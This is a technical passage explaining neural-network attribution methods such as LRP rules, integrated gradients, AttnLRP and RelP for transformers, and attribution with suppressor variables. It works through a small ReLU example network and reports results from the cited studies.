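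This is a fair objection to reading a bad score as proof that a heatmap is useless. It doesn't apply to the comparisons between cat and spaniel or between cube and sphere, which leave the network intact and change only the output to explain. Judging by their critics' account, neither Arras and colleagues nor Binder and colleagues address the argument about root points.

Zheng and colleagues used VGG-16 to test the explanation based on large activations. They passed credit back from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of the positive ones. The two heatmaps differed for the lower layers, but the difference shrank to nothing for the higher layers. Large activations therefore cannot explain why the heatmaps are stable.

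### Why the heatmaps look right

Their explanation is that these methods produce something close to a copy of the input. A ReLU neuron is active when its weights point in roughly the same direction as its input, so the weight vectors of the active neurons all lie on the input's side. The ordinary gradient adds some of these vectors and subtracts others, which produces noise. Methods such as the z+ rule and guided backpropagation leave out the negative terms, so they add up many vectors on the same side and get a total that points towards the input.

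Zheng and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction. With enough neurons, the heatmap approaches the input image, up to scale. They also prove that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below if the neurons' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long. Random weights in a wide layer nearly meet this condition.

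The account explains why a heatmap can still look convincing after the network's weights are randomised. Given a picture of a bird, the arithmetic would produce a sharp outline of the bird even with random weights. In the experiments with VGG-16, heatmaps from the randomised network matched the input more closely than those from the trained one. The trained network's heatmaps kept the bird's edges but lost background details such as leaves and branches, so they do contain some information about what the network has learned to ignore.

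For the z+ rule, the theory is only approximate. Zheng and colleagues drop the division that makes each neuron's shares sum to 1, arguing that rescaling the finished heatmap makes it irrelevant. But each neuron has a different divisor, so dropping the division changes the heatmap's proportions. In the running network at (2, 1), adding up the positive weights and multiplying by the input gives credits of 6 and 2, a ratio of 3 to 1, while the z+ rule gives 4 and 1.

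They also tested the rank-one theory by setting most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. They kept inputs from only 0.25 per cent of the neurons in a fully connected layer, and one row and column of each convolutional kernel. The heatmaps lost much of their content. If the products had fully collapsed to rank one, no change in the upper layers could have had this effect.

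That result rules out a complete collapse in VGG-16, but Sixt and colleagues had not claimed one for convolutional layers, where they expected slower and partly local convergence. Random weights spread credit over the whole grid much as trained weights do. Deleting nearly all the weights forces the credit through a few positions, which remain distinguishable in the layers below. The alignment account is broader because it also covers guided backpropagation, whose matrices contain negative numbers. The two explanations are compatible for the z+ rule, since one describes the pattern that the heatmaps approach and the other explains why the starting point of the backward pass has so little influence on it.

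### Keeping the negative evidence separate

Positive shares cause trouble partly because the z+ rule discards the negative weights. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, keep them by rewriting the network as the difference of two networks that have only non-negative weights. The rewriting depends on the identity

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Applied to the running network, it gives f = g − h, with

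g = max(2x₁, x₂) + max(x₁ + 2x₂, 2) and h = x₂ + 2.

At (2, 1), g is 8 and h is 3, so their difference is the usual 5. Raising an input never lowers g or h, so nothing cancels inside either part. Gradient × input gives credits of 6 and 2 for g, and 0 and 1 for h. Subtracting them gives 6 and 1, the same as for the original network, so the split alone doesn't change the gradient's explanation, though it does separate the evidence on each side. In deep networks the numbers in both parts become enormous, and much of the paper is about limiting their size.

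One of the resulting methods, SplitLRP, applies LRP-ε to the two parts. No negative terms remain for the z+ rule to leave out, so it matters little which of the two rules is used. Zimmermann and Loho tested SplitLRP on ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. The pointing score in the table is the share of images in which the pixel with the most credit lies on the object. The removal score measures how quickly the class score falls as pixels are removed in order of credit. Higher is better for both.

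| Network | Method | Pointing score | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SplitLRP | 0.871 | 1.473 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-γ | 0.680 | 1.918 |
| VGG-16 | Random heatmap | 0.458 | 1.585 |
| ResNet-18 | SplitLRP | 0.587 | 0.697 |
| ResNet-18 | LRP-γ | 0.852 | 1.737 |
| ResNet-18 | Random heatmap | 0.440 | 1.067 |

On VGG-16, SplitLRP found the object more often than LRP-γ, but removing the pixels it ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. Resolution may explain part of this, because the SplitLRP heatmaps for VGG-16 came from a late layer and the other two from the input. On ResNet-18, SplitLRP did worse than LRP-γ on both measures. SplitCAM, another method from the same paper, combines activations and gradients at a chosen layer and had much better results.

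This comparison doesn't measure whether a heatmap changes with the class. The rank-one theorem is a reason to measure this. Every weight in the split network is non-negative, so as long as the activations are too, SplitLRP multiplies the same kind of matrices as the z+ rule. Subtracting one part's heatmap from the other's restores negative credits, but only after both have passed through the full product of matrices.

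## Networks that are not piecewise linear

In a ReLU network, the remainder comes only from kinks, so an expansion is exact if there are none between the root and the input. Many newer networks use smooth activation functions or multiply activations together. They don't have the linear regions that a ReLU network has, so even a root very close to the input usually leaves a remainder.

The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth substitute for max(0, z). It is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large z. Using it for both units of the running network raises the output at (2, 1) from 5 to 5.18 and the output at the origin from 0 to 0.82. The network no longer has a root, because softplus is always positive. Credits relative to the origin should therefore sum to the difference between the two new outputs, 4.36.

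| Activation | Gradient taken | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | just off the origin | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| ReLU | at the input | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Softplus | at the origin | 2.24 | −0.26 | 2.38 |
| Softplus | at the input | 5.57 | 0.81 | −2.03 |

Smoothing spreads each kink over a range of inputs but leaves remainders of about the same size. The remainder is at most M/2 times the squared distance between the two points, where M is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance (the largest operator norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). For the softplus network, M is 1.25 and the squared distance from the origin to (2, 1) is 5, so the remainder is at most about 3.1.

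### A bound for other kinds of credit

*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, by Magamed Taimeskhanov and Damien Garreau, extends this reasoning to any method that is complete relative to a reference x′, sensitive, and linear. Sensitive means that an input which never affects the function gets no credit. Linear means that each input's credit for a sum of two functions is the sum of its credits for the two functions.

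The argument starts with a Taylor expansion of f around any point p, which splits f into an affine function and a remainder r. By linearity, the method can assign credit to these two parts separately. Each term of the affine part depends on one input, so sensitivity gives the other inputs nothing for it, and completeness gives that input the term's whole change since x′. The result is

credit of input i for f = ∂f/∂xᵢ(p) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + credit of input i for r.

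When p is the input and x′ is zero, the first part is gradient × input. Methods that meet the conditions can differ only in how they divide the remainder.

To limit the second part, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that f has continuous second derivatives and that all d inputs lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that a small change in f changes the credits by at most L times the largest change in f's value at any point. Any two input points are at most √d apart, so r is at most Md/2, and the credits for r have a length of at most LMd/2. For an image with 50,176 pixels, this limit is about 25,000 times LM, so it is informative only for functions that are very nearly linear.

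Shapley values satisfy the assumption about L, because they depend on the function's values at a finite number of points. Integrated gradients does not satisfy it, because a function with small values can have large credits. For example, 0.1 · sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.1 in size, but its slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 10 and −10, and so are its credits. A smaller wave with a high enough frequency would have even larger credits. A more direct argument works for integrated gradients, because the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input differs from the gradient at the input by at most M/2 times the line's length.

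Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing them less and less. The formula for the credits may still hold in the limit, but the bound does not. The softplus (1/t) · log(1 + e^{tz}) approaches the ReLU as t grows, but in the running example M is 1.25t, so it grows to infinity.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the integrated gradients credits for softplus approximations of a ReLU network converge to the network's own credits as the softplus gets sharper. In the running example, the credits from the origin are 4.14 and 0.21 for t = 1 and 4.91 and 0.02 for t = 10, approaching the ReLU network's 5 and 0. The credits from a single expansion at the origin do not converge to the ReLU network's, because a softplus has slope ½ at zero however sharp it is. They approach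 2 and −0.5 instead of 4 and −1.

### Softplus in deep Taylor decomposition

With smooth activations, the roots in deep Taylor decomposition would no longer have to stay inside a linear region, but *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* finds that higher-order derivatives become an obstacle. The method expands each neuron's credit to obtain the credits in the layer below. That credit already contains a derivative from the previous expansion, so each expansion raises the order of the derivatives, and a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf point out that it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. A distant root might also need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms for a good approximation.

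In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives are zero inside a linear region. They also vanish in a smooth network if the roots stay fixed, because each is multiplied by the rate at which a root moves. The z+ rule, however, uses moving roots. Its formula splits each credit in fixed proportions and so never computes the higher derivatives, but they may not be small.

### Freezing parts of a transformer

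Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are nonlinear in several further ways. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention layer computes scores for the tokens it can draw on. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values. Both the weights and the values depend on the input. The blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers often use smooth activations and gates that multiply two activations. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers throughout the network.

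Current methods recover an exact sum by writing each nonlinear part as a factor times something linear and treating the factor as a constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) list the usual choices in *RelP*. In the table, σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Part | Formula | Treated as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖvₖ, with weights Aₖ and values vₖ | the weights Aₖ |
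| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | xᵢ / √(mean of the squares + ε) | the denominator |
| SiLU activation | z · σ(z) | σ(z) |
| Gate | a · b | half of the product |

Freezing changes the gradients but not the forward pass. Once every part is frozen, the network consists of sums and multiplications by constants, so its higher derivatives are zero and the gradient × input credits sum to the output, apart from any biases.

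A ReLU already multiplies its input by a factor of 1 or 0, and the ordinary gradient treats that factor as constant. A ReLU's factor is in fact constant throughout a linear region, whereas a smooth activation's factor changes with its input. The frozen network is therefore guaranteed to match the original only at the input where the factors were recorded.

Away from that input, the frozen version can get even the direction of the response wrong. At z = −2, a SiLU outputs −0.24, and its frozen factor is 0.12. With that factor, raising z to −1 would raise the output to −0.12, but the actual output falls to −0.27. The credit of −0.24 at z = −2 is an exact share of the output, but it does not predict the effect of this change.

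Normalisation shows why researchers freeze parts of a network. RMSNorm divides each number in a list by the square root of the list's mean square, so when ε is negligible, doubling every number leaves the output unchanged. For the list (3, 4), the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Gradient × input gives the two numbers credits of 0.54 and −0.54, which sum to zero. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), Ali and colleagues found the same problem in a related layer, LayerNorm, in 2022. With typical settings, an expansion at the input leaves over 99 per cent of the credit in the constant term.

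Freezing the denominator credits the full first output, 0.85, to the first number and nothing to the second. But without the second number, 4, the first output would be 1.41, so these credits leave out the 0.56 by which the 4 lowered it.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero that omits the constant term. This is a weak justification. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the first-order term for an input of 3 is 3,000, while the output is 0.85. The rule conserves credit because it rescales the first-order term to the right total, however large the remainder.

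### Dividing a product

Gates and attention both multiply two quantities that depend on the input, so gradient × input counts the output twice, as it did for x₁x₂ in the section on biases. When a = 2 and b = 3, the product ab is 6, but the credits are 6 + 6 = 12. The half rule halves both credits, giving 3 + 3. To implement it, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write the product as the sum of two halves and treat one as a constant when computing gradients. This keeps the product's value but halves its gradient.

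Freezing either factor also conserves the output, but it gives all 6 to the other factor and nothing to the frozen one. Achtibat and colleagues support the equal split with Shapley values. If both factors start at zero, restoring the second one adds the whole 6, so each factor adds 3 on average over the two orders. They prove more generally that each factor in a product of N factors gets 1/N of the credit.

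This justification depends on the zero reference. Relative to a = 1 and b = 1, the product rises by 5, and both Shapley values and integrated gradients give 2 to a and 3 to b. Zero may not be the natural reference for a gate that is normally half open.

### Giving credit to attention

CP-LRP, proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, freezes the attention weights, so all the credit passes through the values. Suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 0. The output is 3, and CP-LRP credits all of it to the first token. Yet removing the second token would raise the first one's weight to 1 and the output to 4. The second token lowers the output by drawing attention away from the first, and CP-LRP misses this effect because it freezes the weights. More generally, the credits don't show why the model attended where it did.

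AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, assigns credit to the weights as well. It gives half of each product to the value and half to the weight, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax. If score zᵢ produces the weight Aᵢ, and that weight has credit Rᵢ, the score receives

zᵢ · (Rᵢ − Aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

This rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the current scores, and the constant term receives the remaining credit. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a softmax should have such a term because it still outputs equal weights when all scores are zero. They found that methods forcing exact conservation here were often numerically unstable.

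In the two-token example, the first token's value and weight each receive a credit of 1.5. Scores of 1.10 and 0 would produce the example's weights, and the rule gives those scores credits of 0.41 and 0. The other 1.09 of the weight's credit goes to the constant term, so the values and scores together account for only 1.91 of the output of 3.

The division of credit between the scores also depends on an arbitrary offset. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 1.10 from both leaves the weights and the output unchanged. But it changes the credits to 0 and 0.41, which moves all of the scores' credit from the first token to the second. Shifting the pixel values caused the same kind of problem for gradient × input.

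Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on several transformers. For the table's first two columns, they removed parts of the input in order of credit, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of model confidence. The last column is the share of correctly answered questions for which the token with the most credit was part of the answer in the text.

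| Method | ViT-B-16, images | Llama 2 7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP (with LRP-γ for images) | 6.19 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

For images, nearly all the improvement over CP-LRP came from using LRP-γ in the linear layers, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. The attention rules mattered more in the language models. The gap was widest for Mixtral, which has additional softmax layers that route each token to specialised parts of the network. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the question-answering scores were 0.91 and 0.94. The question-answering test assumes the model relied only on the answer's location, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

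### Comparing the credits with leaving a token out

Leave-one-out scores measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses them to judge both methods. It first shows that AttnLRP's credits for a product depend on how the code groups the factors. For x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives credits of 6, 6 and 12, while x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Leaving out any one factor removes the full 24 under either grouping. A single rule applied to all three factors at once would give 8 to each.

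To test this in a trained network, You et al. built an attention layer without a softmax, in which the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. They trained it to recognise small handwritten digits and computed its output in both orders. Although both versions compute the same function, AttnLRP's credits for them had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave the same credits for both versions, but those credits had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores.

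They then compared the methods on BERT, an older language model, using short sentences (SST) and longer texts (IMDB) from film reviews. The table's removal score is similar to the one Achtibat and colleagues used, and higher scores are better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
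| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the short sentences, freezing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation. Most of the gain came from freezing them in the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule fails when large scores are nearly equal because the slopes there are a poor guide to what would happen if one token were removed. In a Taylor expansion, removing a token is a large step, and the remainder is also large.

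CP-LRP's advantage means that this way of giving credit to the attention weights introduced more error than ignoring them. The weights may still be important, since leave-one-out includes their changes. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On the longer reviews, its removal score was less than half that of either LRP method. If a review contains several words of praise, removing any one may change little, although removing them all would change the verdict.

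### Rules for every operation

AttnLRP needs new code for each model design. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), avoids this by defining rules for the basic operations from which all designs are built. When a rule needs a number the software did not store, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation until it can recover the number further back. Rules for 47 operations covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks, including speech and state-space models. On the image classifier VGG, the credits scored 1.77 in a removal test, against 1.69 for a specialised implementation. On questions about a text, the top-ranked token was in the answer 93.70 per cent of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06 per cent for Flan-T5-large.

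A method that covers every operation may still use poor rules. For the sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule that divides the credit in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. Bach and colleagues gave this rule as a bad example in 2015 because it gives positive credit to a term that lowers the sum. Working with smaller operations also allows more ways to group the same calculation, and the choice of grouping changed the credits for x₁x₂x₃.

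A method can also miss a source of credit entirely. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early versions of LRP for transformers did not pass credit through the feed-forward blocks. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods ignored the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. This broke conservation and lost any credit due to a token's position rather than its identity.

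### Frozen factors in circuit finding

Researchers also use these credits to find circuits, the small sets of internal components responsible for a particular behaviour. The direct method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measures the change in the output. Doing this for every component takes many runs. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, so its error is the remainder.

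Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method, RelP, replaces that gradient with the one from the frozen network. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify who receives an object, as in "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to A", with the names swapped in the second prompt. For the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP did better than the original gradient across eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, though the gains were smaller for attention outputs.

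One likely reason is that a frozen factor reflects a wider range of inputs than a gradient does. For a SiLU, the frozen factor σ(z) is the average slope between 0 and z, whereas the gradient is the slope at z. Patching makes a large change, so the average can give a better estimate of its effect. However, correlation does not depend on overall scale, so 0.956 shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but not that they are the right size.

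In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs, setting the remaining neurons to their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and disabling those neurons removed nearly all of it. RelP needed one backward pass and beat integrated gradients, which used ten, in almost all settings.

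This is stronger evidence than conservation because Arora and colleagues ran the test on the original model with nothing frozen. But the attention layers therefore worked normally when they tested individual neurons. In a phrase such as "the secretaries near the cars", a model must find the right noun to choose the verb. With the attention weights frozen, a neuron gets credit only for what it contributes to the values passed along, not for directing attention to that noun.

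Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use the credits to change the behaviour of models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that are not there. Using AttnLRP, they found that these errors often occur when the image or sound receives little credit compared with the text. Their method adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers while the model generates its answer, so that more credit goes to the image or sound. On yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. In image descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent, though the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present. The credits evidently track something that affects the answers,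 but the improvement does not show that the original credits divided the original output correctly, because the method alters the model's internal state.

### A language model as a linear map

If all the nonlinear factors are frozen, a language model without biases multiplies its input by a single matrix. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes this matrix for two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Multiplying the matrix by the input reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, but using the ordinary gradient matrix instead did not reproduce the output.

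Such a small error confirms that the calculation is correct, but the algebra guarantees the match for any model whose parts have this form. The matrix is also specific to one input, because a new prompt changes the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates that determine it. Analysing one matrix therefore does not explain how the model produced it from the input, which may involve much of what the model has learned.

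*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* faces the same issue in networks for self-driving cars. Its method first runs the network on all the sensors together and records each activation's ratio of output to input and the variance in each normalisation layer. It then sends the camera, radar and bias parts through separately with these values fixed, and the parts add up exactly to the original output. The paper accepts that the sensors may still interact through the normalisation factor, but argues that this doesn't matter because the factor rescales every sensor's part equally. Equal rescaling does preserve the proportions within a layer, but the decomposition doesn't show which sensor made the factor large or small, or which one switched a neuron on.

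Different matrices can also match the output exactly at the same input. For the product ab at (2, 3), freezing b gives 3a, freezing a gives 2b, and the half rule gives 1.5a + b. All three equal 6 at that point, but they divide it differently between a and b.

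## What the credits explain about a decision, and what they leave out

At (2, 1), five of the methods described so far assign the inputs non-negative credits that sum to exactly 5, the output of the running example network. But the credit for x₂ ranges from 0 to 2.2 across these methods.

| Method | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | What the credits compare the input with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest root of the whole network | 4.8 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.8), the closest input with an output of zero |
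| Integrated gradients from zero | 5 | 0 | every point on the straight line from (0, 0) |
| w² rule | 2.8 | 2.2 | for each hidden unit, the closest input that switches it off |
| z+ rule | 4 | 1 | for each hidden unit, the same input with its supporting values shrunk until the unit switches off |
| z-B rule, limits 0 and 3 | 3 | 2 | for each hidden unit, the same input with every value moved towards the limit that lowers the sum, until the unit switches off |

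Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The nearest root shows what separates this input from the closest input with zero output, and integrated gradients shows how the output builds up as both inputs grow from zero. The three propagation rules are harder to describe because their comparisons use a separate reference for each hidden unit. All five rows add up to 5, so conservation gives no basis for choosing between them, just as it gave none for ruling out the trivial heatmaps.

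In practice, the choice of reference can change which inputs receive credit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a network by Mamalakis and colleagues that predicts a year's global mean temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. With a reference of zero, the credits explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference, they explain why 2022 was warmer than that period, and they highlight land and the midlatitude oceans. With 2025 as the reference, they explain a difference of only 0.3°C and are small everywhere.

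Users of these methods often don't know which question they have asked. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to the survey, the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and researchers should report the assumptions behind their credits. That would help, but someone with a specific purpose also needs to know whether the credits are suitable for it.

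### Comparing two classes

A classifier decides by comparing logits, so the credits for one logit explain only part of the decision. Suppose f is the logit for class A and 2h₂ is the logit for class B. At (2, 1) these logits are 5 and 4, so the network chooses A. The table gives the credits from integrated gradients with a zero reference.

| Quantity | Value | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
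| Logit of A, h₁ + h₂ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Logit of B, 2h₂ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference, h₁ − h₂ | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Judging by A's logit alone, x₂ looks irrelevant. It actually counts against the decision, because it raises the logit of B.

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10x₂ to both logits would raise the credit of x₂ by 10 for each class without changing any probability. With two classes, the logit of A minus the logit of B is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 1 makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. With more classes, each rival has its own difference, and the analyst has to choose one, for example by asking why the network scored "horse" above "car".

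The difference is itself the output of a ReLU network, so we can decompose it in the same ways as a single logit. Its roots are the inputs where the two classes tie. When both hidden units are active, the difference equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 2, and the nearest root to (2, 1) is (1.9, 1.3). Both units are active there too, so the expansion is exact, with credits of 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. The credit of x₂ has changed from −2 to 0.9 because a low x₂ favours A, and its value of 1 is high compared with zero but low compared with 1.3.

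For integrated gradients and gradient × input, decomposing the difference between two class scores gives the same result as subtracting one class's credits from the other's. This is not true of the z+ rule. It gives x₁ and x₂ credits of 4 and 1 for A and 2 and 2 for B, so subtraction gives 2 and −1. Applied directly to h₁ − h₂, the rule drops the negative weight on h₂ and gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Subtraction also helps little in a deep network whose z+ heatmaps hardly depend on the class, because the difference between two multiples of the same pattern is another multiple of it.

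### Inputs that act together

The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes a logical AND when each input is either 0 or 1. At (1, 1), integrated gradients from zero gives each input a credit of 0.5. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same output and the same credits at that point. But setting one input to zero lowers the AND function's output from 1 to 0 and the average only to 0.5, and the credits don't show this difference.

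Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, address this with Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The credit of x₁ is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can divide it among them and find how much of it depends on x₂. For two different inputs i and j and a reference x′, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

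An input's main effect is its credit minus its interactions. All the main effects and interactions sum to f(x) − f(x′), counting each interaction in the table twice, once for each order of the two inputs.

| Function and input | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction, each order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, at (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND unit, at (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
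| Product x₁x₂, at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Running network, at (2, 1) | 4.65 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 5 |

In the running example, x₂ has zero credit because its negative main effect cancels its positive interaction with x₁. However, because both inputs rise together along the path from zero, half of the product's output appears as main effects, even though neither input produces any output alone.

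The second derivatives of a ReLU network at the input show no interactions, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus after training. The table's figures for the AND unit and the running network are the limits as the softplus gets sharper. A smoother softplus needs fewer gradient evaluations, but the interactions describe a function less like the original network.

Janizek and colleagues tested two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "not". In a separate test on artificial data with 20 known interactions, they removed the interactions that each method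 ranked highest and retrained the network. Integrated Hessians identified the important interactions in fewer removals than every other method except an approximation of a Shapley-based index, which would have taken about 1,000 hours to process 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each.

A Taylor expansion has interaction terms. In the first section, the remainder of 3 for the function x₁x₂ − 1 was one of these terms, the product of the two inputs' distances from the root. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses such terms to define the attribution problem and to describe fourteen existing methods in one framework.

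*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extends deep Taylor decomposition to second order for networks that measure how similar two inputs are. Such a network turns each input into a list of features, multiplies the matching features and adds the products. The score can then be divided among pairs of entries, one from each input. For example, without the bias of h₂, the running network's hidden layer turns (2, 1) into (3, 4) and (1, 1) into (1, 3), so their similarity is 3 · 1 + 4 · 3 = 15. The pair of first entries gets 10, the pair of second entries gets 5, and the two mixed pairs get nothing.

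In a network without biases, the zero-order and first-order terms of the similarity score's expansion close to the origin vanish, so only the pair terms remain. They equal a sum of products of gradient × input credits, with one product per feature. Eberle and colleagues' method, BiLRP, replaces gradient × input with LRP-γ, which is less noisy. BiLRP conserves the similarity score when the biases are zero, and reduces to the gradient version when γ is zero. It runs LRP once for each feature of each input, so it doesn't need to store a credit for every pair of neurons in every layer.

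*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts BiLRP to language models with special rules for the transformer's layers. BiLRP gives a credit to each pair of inputs, one from each item compared, so its output can be impractically large. Two images of 50,176 pixels each have about 2.5 billion pairs. Credits for pairs also miss interactions that require three or more inputs.

A heatmap also doesn't show which property of an input mattered. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the waves in each heartbeat. The network could have responded to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it, and a cardiologist would interpret each of these differently.

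### Credit without any link to the target

An input can receive credit even though it contains no information about the target, the quantity the network is supposed to predict. If such an input still improves the prediction, statisticians call it a suppressor variable. The second input in Kindermans and colleagues' example, where the inputs are y + ε and ε, is a suppressor variable.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a suppressor can even have the larger weight. In their example, two channels of brain measurements are recorded under two conditions. The first channel averages 1.5 under one condition and −1.5 under the other, while the second averages zero under both. Because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, adding them cancels some of it, and the best linear classifier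 gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, the second 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong part of the brain.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many popular methods on a similar problem. The target is 1 or −1, the first input is the target plus noise, and the second input is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, the paper's optimal classifier has weights of 0.70 and −0.71. The paper counts an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so under this definition the second input should get no credit.

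The gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and several other methods failed this test. Wilming and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct credit, weight times distance from the reference, is also generally nonzero. The methods that passed all used the correlations in the data, as does deep Taylor decomposition with a PatternAttribution root. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also found that many popular methods did poorly on a benchmark with known suppressors.

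One can reply, as with Kindermans and colleagues' example, that the credits describe the model, which does use the suppressor. Changing the suppressor's weight from −0.71 to zero would raise the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48.

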